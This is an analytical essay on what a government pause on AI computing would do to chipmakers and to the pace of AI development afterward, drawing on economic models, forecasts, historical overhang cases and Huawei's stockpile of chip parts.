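In *AI helped save the chip industry* (2025), Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues that advanced chipmaking now depends on AI. Each new process costs more to develop and brings smaller performance gains, he writes, and customers outside AI have little interest in more expensive chips. In his view, if AI demand disappeared, advanced chipmaking would become unsustainable unless the industry found another reason to keep investing.

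Part of his evidence is out of date. He cited signs that AI progress was slowing and that large technology companies were cutting orders, but AI has since advanced greatly and chip orders have grown enormously. His argument about investment does not depend on why demand disappears, however, and a pause would remove much of that demand by law.

The main argument that a halt would hurt chipmakers less is that AI companies have taken capacity that other customers wanted. CNAS reports that Apple has said it is constrained by the supply of TSMC chips. TSMC has reserved some capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, at lower prices, in case AI demand fades. It can also move work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines, and it has been converting 5-nanometer tools to make 3-nanometer chips.

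Demand for other chips is uneven, though. Wei said in July that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets, and in October he was still cautious about those markets' prospects for 2027. He described demand for most ordinary chips made on older processes as "not that strong". Server processors are selling very well, but largely because AI agents need them, so a near-total shutdown would reduce demand for them too.

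I think the reply works for existing factories and Kumar is right about new ones. Once a company has built a factory, it gains by selling any chip that brings in more than its variable cost. On the assumptions in the TSMC example, variable costs are 10 to 20 percent of revenue, so TSMC could cut its prices by up to 80 percent to attract other customers and still lose less than by leaving its lines idle.

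A new fab also has to earn back its construction cost, and selling phone chips at a large discount would not do that. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real and that misjudging it would be a disaster for TSMC. A short pause with a credible end date might leave his expansion plans mostly intact. A long pause, or a law letting governments stop AI computing again at short notice, could make every chipmaker demand a higher expected return before building anything.

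### Halt, conversion and storage compared

Nvidia's accounts allow a rough comparison of the three production choices. The calculation assumes that without a pause, Nvidia's data center sales would have stayed at last quarter's $107.6 billion, and that its suppliers receive 25.2 percent of that, the share left after gross margin. Under a full halt, sales stop on the first day. Under conversion, suppliers earn nothing from the converted lines for four months, then half of what Nvidia used to pay them. Under storage, one buyer buys every chip and sells them all when the pause ends.

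At the rate of price decline described earlier, stored chips lose about 24 percent of their value each year. A buyer who purchases chips at a steady rate throughout the pause holds them for half its length on average, so the stock ends a one-year pause worth about 13 percent less than its purchase price and a two-year pause worth about 23 percent less.

All the amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, for a pause of one year and then of two.

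| Choice | Nvidia's lost gross profit | Suppliers' lost sales | Purchase price of stored chips | Buyer's loss at restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 322 / 644 | 108 / 217 | None | None |
| Conversion | 322 / 644 | 72 / 127 | None | None |
| Storage at market price | None | None | 430 / 861 | 55 / 200 |
| Storage at production cost | 322 / 644 | None | 108 / 217 | None unless prices fall by about three quarters |

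These totals leave out Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, as well as the growth that Nvidia expected. Adding the totals together would not give the cost to society, because much of Nvidia's lost profit is money that its customers would keep and could spend on something else.

Conversion reduces the losses of Nvidia's suppliers by about a third in the first year and by 42 percent over two years, but it does not reduce Nvidia's own. The assumption that other chips replace half the revenue is a guess. Half is probably too high for packaging firms, which have few other products to make, and for memory makers if the extra supply lowers prices across the market.

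A buyer who paid only production cost could make a large profit on paper. After a two-year pause, the chips would still be worth about $660 billion if prices followed their usual trend. Nvidia would have little reason to accept that price unless the alternative was to sell nothing.

The estimate of resale value may be too high, because the buyer would be selling two years of production at once to customers who might not yet have enough electricity to run the chips. However, CNAS reports that renting an H100, which Nvidia released in 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier because demand was strong. Old chips can evidently hold their value in a shortage, but a large stockpile would make a shortage at the restart less likely.

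Extending the pause would make storage much more expensive. If governments stopped buying after two years but kept the chips in storage for two more, the stock would lose 43 percent of its remaining value. The stockpile would also compete with new chips after the restart, so government purchases during the pause might displace some of suppliers' later sales.

A government that only wanted the factories to survive could spend much less than it would on buying and storing the chips. In the middle case of the TSMC example, fixed costs are about 31 percent of revenue. If Nvidia's other suppliers had similar costs, covering the fixed costs of their idle lines would take about $34 billion a year, less than a third of the amount needed to buy the chips at production cost. The true figure is probably higher, because most suppliers are less profitable than TSMC and spend a larger share of their revenue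 on fixed costs.

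## How more chips speed up AI development after a pause

A larger stock of chips at the restart would speed up AI development, but not in proportion to the number of chips. Four times as many chips might permanently double the pace of research, or they might produce a one-time improvement in AI and leave the pace unchanged. Researchers have built models that predict each outcome, and estimates differ most for very large stockpiles.

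### From chips to progress

Additional compute can speed up AI development by three routes.

**Larger training runs.** With four times the chips, a company can finish the same training run in roughly a quarter of the time, or train a new model with four times as much computation in the same time. However, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the start of a project and the finished product. Chips already in powered data centers would avoid part of that delay.

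AI researchers look for better methods by testing ideas, often on small models. More chips let them run more tests at once, or larger ones. But many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so four times as many chips would lead to less than four times as many discoveries.

A company with more chips can run more copies of an AI system that writes code and plans experiments. These copies contribute more to research as models improve. The experiments they plan also need chips, so a company can have more AI researchers than it has compute to run their experiments.

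Blocking one of these routes may achieve little while the others stay open. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next pretraining run, the first large stage of training a model. Smaller-scale research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

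Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company kept to this throughout the takeoff, Lifland expects that AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later than it otherwise would. A short restriction on which models are used for research could therefore matter more than a longer delay to one training run.

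### Three meanings of a jump

People who warn that AI will "jump" after a pause may have any of three comparisons in mind.

- **Above the old level.** AI becomes more capable than it was on the day the pause began. Almost any restart eventually leads to this, so it says little about chips.
- **Faster than the old pace.** AI improves more each month than it did just before the pause.
- **Above the no-pause path.** AI becomes more capable than it would have been on the same date if nobody had paused.

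After a pause, AI development can easily move faster than it did before and still be behind where it would have been without the pause, because the extra speed may not make up for the lost time.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a demanding test for rapid progress after a limit on training compute. The limit has to end suddenly, or companies have to evade it. Progress also has to be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the limit, though it doesn't have to overtake that path.

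After a pause, AI development could get further than it would have without one only if the pause itself added something. For example, a government might buy more chips than companies would have bought, or researchers might discover better methods because they had less compute. Continued production alone would at most keep the stock of chips as large as it would have been without the pause, and developers would still lack the research that companies skipped.

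### Gan's progress equation

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how far growing compute lets a company catch up. He models the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. He takes the period's length without a pause, 18 months, from the AI Futures Project.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Its rate of change is

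dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the company's total compute and x is the share it devotes to improving its models, so xK is research compute. The term φ(F) is research productivity, the progress the company gets from a given amount of research compute when its best model has capability F. The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace of progress responds to research compute. Gan sets it at one half, so four times the research compute doubles the pace.

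He also assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. Since the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, this growth alone doubles the pace every 12 months. Better models, represented by φ, speed up research further. In the scenario, research at the end of the takeoff period is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. Together, the two effects raise the pace 28-fold over 18 months.

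The equation roughly captures all three routes. Research compute covers both training runs and experiments, while φ represents the help that better AI gives to research. The equation does not distinguish a company that uses its chips for one huge training run from one that uses them for thousands of small tests.

### A 12-month pause, step by step

Suppose the company stops all capabilities research for the first 12 months of the takeoff period, while its stock of chips keeps growing as planned. When the pause ends, it returns the usual share of its compute to research.

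Research productivity depends only on capability, and the company has to cover the same range of capability with or without a pause, so the φ term cancels out of the comparison. That leaves the amount of research needed, which can be measured in months of work at the starting level of compute.

Without a pause, the company works at 1 times the starting pace in month 0, 2 times in month 12 and 2.83 times in month 18, leaving out the gains from better models. Adding up the 18 months gives

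(12 / ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 31.7 months of work.

With the pause, the company starts in month 12 at twice the starting pace and finishes in some month T. It has to do the same amount of work:

(12 / ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 2) = 31.7.

This gives 2^(T/12) = 3.83, so T is about 23.2 months. The takeoff period lasts 11.2 months after the restart instead of 18, so it ends only 5.2 months late even though the company lost 12 months.

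Gan gives the general formula for a pause at the start. If the pause lasts δ months and the takeoff would otherwise last T₀ months, the delay at the end is

(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γδ) − 1) × e^(−γT₀)],

where γ is the growth rate of compute multiplied by ε, or 0.058 a month in this scenario.

If compute also stands still for the 12 months, the company restarts with the chips it had when the pause began. Its compute then grows as it would have without the pause, so the takeoff still lasts 18 months and ends 12 months late, in month 30. This result does not depend on the power ε, because only the takeoff's starting date has changed.

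In this model, continued growth in compute eventually cancels more than half of the delay that a one-year pause would otherwise cause. The company reaches the first tenth of the capability range 9.2 months late, the halfway point 6.0 months late and the end 5.2 months late.

In this scenario, research at the restart goes twice as fast as it did before the pause. But a company that had never paused would by then have better models as well as the same chips, and would be improving almost four times as fast as before the pause. The restart is therefore a jump only relative to the pre-pause pace. The restarted company moves at about half the pace it would have had that month without a pause, and it never gets ahead of the no-pause path.

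A company that pauses passes through each level of capability faster than it would have without the pause, because it reaches that level later and with more compute. In the last days of the takeoff, its pace is about 35 percent higher than an unpaused company's would have been at the same capability. That figure is the relevant one for people who worry about the speed of the final stage, even though the pause delays that stage.

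A larger stock of chips also doesn't force companies to develop AI faster. Gan calculates that a company restarting a year late could follow its original path exactly with an eighth of its compute instead of half, freeing three eighths for customers or safety research. Whether a company would hold back depends on the rules at the restart and on its competitors.

### How much the delay varies

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates. The table applies his equation to other assumptions, changing one part of the 12-month example in each row. The takeoff without a pause lasts 18 months unless the row gives another length.

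| Assumption | Delay at the end of the takeoff (months) |
|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 5.2 |
| Takeoff would last 9 months without a pause | 8.1 |
| Takeoff would last 36 months without a pause | 2.0 |
| Pause starts in month 10 | 8.5 |
| Pause lasts 24 months | 12.5 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 6.7 |
| Compute grows 2.2-fold a year | 7.2 |
| Power of 0.7 instead of 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Compute stands still during the pause | 12.0 |

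How much the extra chips help depends heavily on the length of the takeoff. A company with three years of work ahead of it has plenty of time to benefit from them, whereas one with nine months has little. The length is also very uncertain. Gan cites AI Futures Project forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

A later pause delays the company more because it loses months in which it would have had more compute. The delay also depends on how fast compute grows, and fourfold a year is probably too fast for recent conditions. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute grew about 2.2-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold rate for chips worldwide.

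The next table uses the equation with the 2.5-fold rate to show what the factories contribute. It assumes a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, a company whose compute follows the world's stock of chips, and enough data centers to install every chip at once. It also assumes that factory output grows at its usual rate once deliveries resume.

| Chip production during the pause | Delay at the end of the takeoff (months) |
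|---|---|
| Output keeps growing | 6.7 |
| Computing power of output frozen | 9.5 |
| Work in progress only, deliveries resume at once | 10.8 |
| Work in progress only, deliveries resume after 8 months | 13.7 |

The delay in the last row is longer than the pause itself. If the factories need eight months to deliver chips again, the halt keeps slowing AI development well after governments lift the restrictions. Idling the factories for a year instead of letting them grow would therefore add about four to seven months to the delay.

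These figures probably overstate the effect of production in the first months after a restart, because a shortage of electricity would keep some of the new chips switched off. They also leave out how a company short of chips might respond. It could move compute from customers to research, which would shorten all four delays.

### How much faster with ten times the compute?

The AI Futures Project expects compute to matter more than Gan does. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the takeoff about five times faster, which corresponds to raising compute to a power of about 0.7. With a power of one half, a tenfold increase makes the takeoff only 3.2 times faster.

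A plausible reason for the higher figure is that ten times the compute lets a company both find better methods sooner and apply them in larger training runs. But some work takes time however many chips a company owns. A training run has many steps that must run in order, and chips spend more of their time exchanging data when more of them work on the same run.

Forethought, a research organization, uses the fivefold estimate to criticize Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030 but let compute keep growing. Forethought calls this growing stock of compute dry tinder because it would speed up AI development if the deal collapsed.

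Under Plan A, compute grows by a factor of about 10^0.7, or fivefold, each year from 2030 to 2033, for a total increase of roughly 100-fold. One more year at that rate, followed by six years of much slower growth, multiplies compute by about 100 again, making the total increase about 10,000-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes the takeoff five times faster, the 100-fold increase would make it 5² = 25 times faster, and the 10,000-fold increase would make it 5⁴ = 625, or about 600, times faster.

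| Increase in compute | Speedup with a power of one half | Speedup at five times per tenfold increase | How many times larger the second figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 6.3-fold | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 100 | 625 | 6.3 |

The first two rows correspond to one and two years of continued chip production at the recent rate. For pauses of that length, the choice of model hardly matters, since both give a takeoff about 1.5 to 4 times faster. Their estimates differ greatly only if the pause is very long or chip production is much faster.

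On the AI Futures Project's estimate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year shrinks to about two weeks after a hundredfold increase in compute, and to 14 hours after a 10,000-fold increase. If research speed instead grows with the square root of compute, the takeoff shrinks to about five weeks and just under four days, respectively. The 10,000-fold figures deserve little trust, because nobody has observed how AI research responds to such a large increase without gradual growth in between, and the steps that cannot run in parallel would matter most in that case.

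The speedups in the table also assume that the chip stock stays constant during the takeoff. In the 12-month example, four times the compute doubled the pace at every point after the restart but shortened the takeoff only from 18 months to 11.2, a factor of 1.6. The factor was less than two because a shorter takeoff leaves less time for more chips to arrive.

Forethought also raises the possibility that, without a large stockpile, a shortage of compute would keep AI from speeding up its own development very much. Extra chips could then turn a slow takeoff into a fast one, a change that can't be described by a simple multiplier equal to the increase in chips raised to a constant power.

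### A model in which growth matters more than the stock

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the relationship between compute and AI's time horizon, which it uses to measure progress. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half of the time. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

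In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments, and each new idea can be harder to find than the last. They show that constant growth in compute then leads to constant growth in the time horizon:

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute.

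The constant c comes from past data. Progress halves if the growth of compute halves, and eventually stops if compute stops growing, even when the company keeps a huge number of chips running. With Gan's equation, by contrast, a company with constant compute keeps improving its models at an increasing rate, because better models make research more productive.

The two models therefore have different implications for a restart. According to Whitfill and colleagues, a sudden tenfold increase in compute would raise the time horizon, which would then grow at the same rate as compute. Because OpenAI's compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, the horizon would eventually rise about tenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the old rate. Part of this increase would come with the first large training run and the rest as researchers found better algorithms.

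This implies that if chip production continues during a pause, AI development catches up almost completely afterward. Training compute returns to its no-pause path as soon as the pause ends. Algorithms take longer, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate that such a gap halves in a matter of months while compute is growing quickly. If the stock of chips instead stays constant during the pause and then resumes growing, the time horizon ends up delayed by the full length of the pause, as in Gan's model.

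The evidence for the relationship between training compute and time horizon is reasonable but narrow. It comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the developers had used the same methods at several sizes. Models trained with more compute had longer time horizons, and the pattern was similar in both families. A common slope explained about 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests, and 95 percent after an adjustment for inefficient training. The researchers do not regard this evidence as decisive, partly because the gains seemed to level off at the top of the range.

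The test also covers only the speedup from larger training runs. It cannot measure how much faster researchers find new algorithms when they have more chips for experiments, which is the part of the model that matters most for a long pause.

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude a takeoff driven by AI doing research. They assume that experiments need so much compute that additional researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. Their model is therefore more useful for a pause that begins before AI can do most AI research. For a pause during the takeoff, the equation with φ is the better description, provided AI researchers are as useful as Gan assumes.

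One forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. Under these plans, AI that completes one-month tasks half of the time is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the projected delay is seven years. If compute is as important as the forecast assumes, slower growth in chip supply could delay such AI by years even without a pause.

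### Software progress during a pause

Every example so far assumes that research stops completely until the restart. But most compute pauses would leave companies some hardware, which their researchers could use to look for better methods.

If the pace of research scales with the square root of compute, a company that keeps 10 percent of its compute for research retains 32 percent of its pace and makes about 3.8 months of ordinary progress in a year of pause. Under the AI Futures Project's estimate, it retains 20 percent of its pace and makes 2.4 months of progress. If compute is cut by 99 percent, the company makes 1.2 months of progress a year under the square-root assumption and about two weeks under the AI Futures Project's estimate.

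The delay is somewhat shorter if the company keeps working with a small share of its compute during the pause. In the 12-month example, a complete stop delayed the end of the takeoff by 5.2 months. The delay would have been 4.9 months if the company had kept working with 1 percent of its original compute, and 4.2 months with 10 percent.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total computation used in the original experiments and the processing power of the hardware they ran on.

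Many improvements needed surprisingly little computation. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with all its models trained on one machine with eight GPUs, each far weaker than an H100. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation in total, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed no long training run to show that they worked, though some of the nine required a lot of hardware for short tests.

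Barnett found that limiting compute to the amount used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would have blocked only about half of the algorithmic improvements he examined. A limit of eight H100s would also have blocked about half. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

The half of the improvements that survived may have helped more or less than the other half, since the study counts improvements without measuring their size. It also covers only published experiments. Failed attempts could have used far more compute, and a method that works on a small model often needs compute-intensive tests before a company will trust it in a large one. The study leaves out improvements to later stages of training, which have become very important.

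Other limitations point in the opposite direction. Researchers who had plenty of chips did not try hard to use fewer, so some of the blocked improvements might have been possible with smaller experiments. A long shortage would also push researchers towards methods that need little compute to develop. If some of those methods also work at large scale, companies could combine them with the full stock of chips at the restart. This is the most likely way for a pause to leave AI more advanced than it would have been without one.

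A fixed cap would become stricter over time. The computation used for the catalogued improvements, excluding those that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the processing power of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If both trends continued until 2028, a typical improvement would take about 1,000 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would then block much more than half of such improvements.

A percentage cut to a large company's chips looks much weaker by this measure. At the end of 2025, a 99 percent cut would have left OpenAI with about 17,000 H100-equivalents, or 17 times the hardware projected for a typical improvement in 2028. OpenAI could still have tested many new ideas, but it would have struggled to confirm them in a frontier-size model or to run many AI researchers alongside the tests.

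The gains from software progress and chip production multiply at the restart. Barnett cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5. At the lower rate, two years of ordinary software progress make each chip nine times as effective for training. The table shows how much the effective training compute of the whole chip stock would rise during a two-year pause. In the middle row, software progress continues at half its usual rate, for a threefold gain over the two years.

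| Software progress during the pause | Chip output keeps growing | Computing power of output frozen | Work in progress only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Half the usual rate | 19-fold | 8.4-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Usual rate | 57-fold | 25-fold | 13-fold |

Idle factories with ordinary software progress lead to a 13-fold rise, compared with 6.3-fold for growing factories with no software progress. A government that stopped chip production but ignored research on algorithms could therefore face a bigger jump than one that did the reverse. The bottom row is unlikely after a 90 percent cut in compute because researchers depend heavily on experiments, and the top row is just as unlikely unless governments restrict the research itself.

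A ban on using new methods would not remove this effect, because researchers can know about a method long before anyone applies it. Under Plan A, companies could keep inventing algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods almost immediately. Unlike stored chips, the methods would not need their own buildings or electricity.

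## Evidence for and against a jump at restart

No government has ever halted AI computing and then allowed it again, so all the evidence about a restart is indirect. Most of it is about whether chips accumulate and how quickly AI companies can get them. Much less of it is about capability, which might not rise suddenly even if compute did.

### Pauses in other technologies

In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger published a study for the research group AI Impacts on whether other technologies had ever shown an overhang. He looked for cases where a technology improved along a clear trend until something outside it, such as a war or a law, stopped progress while an important input kept improving. When the pause ended, the better input would have to produce a burst of progress that returned the technology to its old trend. For AI the input would be chips, and for vehicles it might be engines.

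Heninger looked for a jump at restart in several hundred graphs from two collections. One had 135 entries, mostly on cost and production, and the other had 21 case studies, mostly on performance records. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed. Only one case came close to showing such a jump.

The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, though private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. An earlier pause in the record had led to no catch-up.

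Even the most expensive of these cars cost no more than tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suspects that if the record had mattered more, somebody would have put a jet engine in a car earlier and the jump would have been smaller.

Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also paused and then caught up, but for technical reasons. Cable makers, for example, had to make three design changes at once before their fourth generation worked. Heninger found no usable data on production costs for alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden drop in the price of alcohol.

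A reader then suggested the naval treaty of 1922, which limited battleships until 1936. Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang in the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in the other great powers' navies. After talking to a naval history blogger, he stopped trusting the figures because they mixed warships with auxiliary vessels and active ships with reserves, and some seemed wrong by a factor of ten. World War II also explains most of the American growth better than the treaty does, since US tonnage in those same figures rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

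Heninger concluded that overhang is plausible for AI but should not be expected by default. He thought progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all. Temporary bans often lead to lasting restrictions. Biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and adopted strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Investors and students also lose interest in a field under a ban. A ban on AI would also take away many of the chipmakers' customers, whereas jet engine makers never depended on people who build record-breaking cars.

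Only a handful of the technologies in the study's several hundred graphs could have shown an overhang, because most never went through a pause imposed from outside. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the number of graphs might suggest. But it measures performance, not just the supply of an input, so it is relevant to whether capability would jump.

### Is AI different?

The main reply to Heninger is that most technologies advance through research on their own designs, so when that research stops, nothing accumulates that could speed up later progress. AI progress, however, depends heavily on compute, which other companies make and improve. If a lack of compute holds AI back, a pause gives compute time to accumulate. The land speed record fits this explanation because aircraft makers paid for the engines that car builders needed.

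The argument for a jump at restart assumes that someone keeps paying for better chips during the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly every input to AI progress, including chip research, new factories, algorithms and staff. A sharp jump would be more believable if a pause held back one input while the others kept growing.

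One commenter on the essay replied to Heninger that Nvidia had sold graphics cards to gamers long before the AI boom, and that inference would keep growing under a ban on large training runs. The argument about games is weaker now that data centers bring in almost all of Nvidia's revenue, but the one about inference still holds. The reply is therefore strong if the pause only bans large training runs, but weak if it is a near-total shutdown, unless governments buy the chips.

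The same commenter estimated that a three-year pause could end with training runs 32,000 times larger. The commenter multiplied a 64-fold gain in compute per dollar by an equal gain from software and an eightfold rise in spending. The figure for compute per dollar is far too high, since at the recent rate it rises only 2.3-fold in three years. With that rate and a threefold software improvement each year, training runs would be about 500 times larger. Even this assumes that a pause slows neither software research nor the growth of AI companies' budgets.

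### The slack that AI used up after 2022

Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that AI has already had one overhang. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. Vast amounts of text were available for training, and most office work already happened on computers, where AI could help.

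Newman says the world's AI computing capacity grew 1,000-fold between the beginning of 2022 and May 2026, when he was writing, an average doubling time of about five months. He puts the recent doubling time at seven months, so growth was probably fastest early on, when the industry had the most slack. There is now a shortage, as factories have less and less other production to give up for AI.

Chip factories in 2022 were in a similar position to factories converted to consumer chips during a pause. Demand from gaming had kept them busy and paid for their improvement, and AI companies could then take over much of their capacity. Little such capacity is available now, but factories would recreate it if they spent a two-year pause making phone and PC chips. Stored accelerators would still be available sooner than new ones from those factories.

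The comparison with a pause fails in one important respect, because nobody was holding AI research back before 2022. Developers were already training larger models every year, and the change was in how many people wanted to use them. The data that Whitfill and colleagues use also show no break in capability, since AI's time horizon grew at the same rate before and after ChatGPT. The spare capacity let that trend continue and let far more people use AI. Newman's account is therefore good evidence that the supply of AI compute can grow very quickly when there is spare capacity, but it does not show a jump in capability.

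### Room to grow without new chips

A lab could get a sudden increase in compute even without a stockpile. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and other uses. Epoch AI considers these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

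Suppose a lab has 15 percent of the world's compute when a pause begins. Factories finish only their work in progress, so the world's stock grows 1.4-fold. If the lab doubles its share to 30 percent after the restart, its own compute rises 2.8-fold. Two years of frozen factory output would give it the same increase if its share stayed at 15 percent. One company's compute can therefore jump at restart even when a halt in chip production has limited the world's total.

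OpenAI and Anthropic were already growing by taking compute from others without a pause. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. (The 2.2-fold figure used earlier comes from a different Epoch AI estimate.) In one Epoch AI illustration, two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total double their share in two and a half years and have about 80 percent after five. The later a pause begins, the less room the leading labs will have to grow this way.

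How fast a lab could get a larger share of the chips depends on money and on other users' contracts. A transfer can be quick if the owner has no better use for its chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (an xAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Most owners would be slower to give up chips that their customers were using.

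All of these figures concern compute and do not show how much better a lab's models would become.

### Huawei's stock of dies and memory

Huawei built up a large stock of parts for its Ascend accelerators before the United States tightened its export controls. This stockpile is probably the best recent example of what happens to stored AI hardware.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put the stock at more than 2.9 million logic dies, which TSMC had made in violation of export controls. They also count 13 million stacks of HBM that reached China. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those directly, including 7 million in the month between when the US announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and when they took full effect. A short notice period before a production ban could prompt a similar rush.

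The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a lower count of more than 2 million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. That is enough for 1 million Ascend 910Cs, which use two dies each. CSIS also thought the stored HBM would last more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025).

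The parts did end up in finished accelerators. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies and an older type of HBM.

Epoch AI has estimated how quickly Huawei used the memory. The table shows its figures converted to 16-gigabyte stacks and uses its assumption that a fifth of the accelerators failed in packaging.

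| Stored HBM | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Stock in China before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's part of it, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 |
| Used by the end of 2025, for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs | 7.6 |
| Left for 2026, enough for 280,000 910Cs | 2.8 |

The stored HBM was therefore enough for about 1.2 million accelerators, which Huawei made over roughly two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's total output rose from 507,000 Ascends in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025, an increase of about 60 percent. The stock kept production growing, but without a sudden surge. Huawei may have been rationing parts it could not replace. A company that expected new deliveries after a restart would have less reason to ration its stock.

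High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the first part to run short. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could increasingly replace TSMC's dies with its own, but Chinese memory makers could not replace the foreign HBM. With enough HBM, Huawei could have made almost 1.2 million accelerators in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues.

The shortage became obvious in 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by late August. Huawei raised the quoted price of its next accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, by 20 to 50 percent in two months as HBM became more expensive, according to a Reuters report in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *HBM smuggling* that by November Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM.

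Even so, Epoch AI now estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million accelerators. Patel and colleagues had expected fewer than a million without more foreign HBM. Half of the 1.5 million are a version of the Ascend 950 that uses slower memory instead of HBM.

The scarcest part would limit how useful a stockpile of chip parts is after a compute pause. If factories stored ten million logic dies but only enough HBM for one million accelerators, companies could assemble one million accelerators at the restart. They could use some of the remaining dies with slower memory, as Huawei did, but would get less performance from them.

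Huawei's stockpile is much weaker evidence about capability. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. A company restarting with the Nvidia chips and software it had used before the pause would avoid most of that trouble.

### From delivered chips to a better model

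Even with enough chips, a company needs time to turn them into a more capable model. Installation can be quick if the building and power supply are ready. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from hardware it received in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Building a new site takes much longer. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's planned Hyperion cluster, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

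Epoch AI finds that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier models will reach that limit around 2027. A model that needed a nine-month run would arrive most of a year after a restart. A company in a hurry could use more chips to finish sooner, or train a smaller model.

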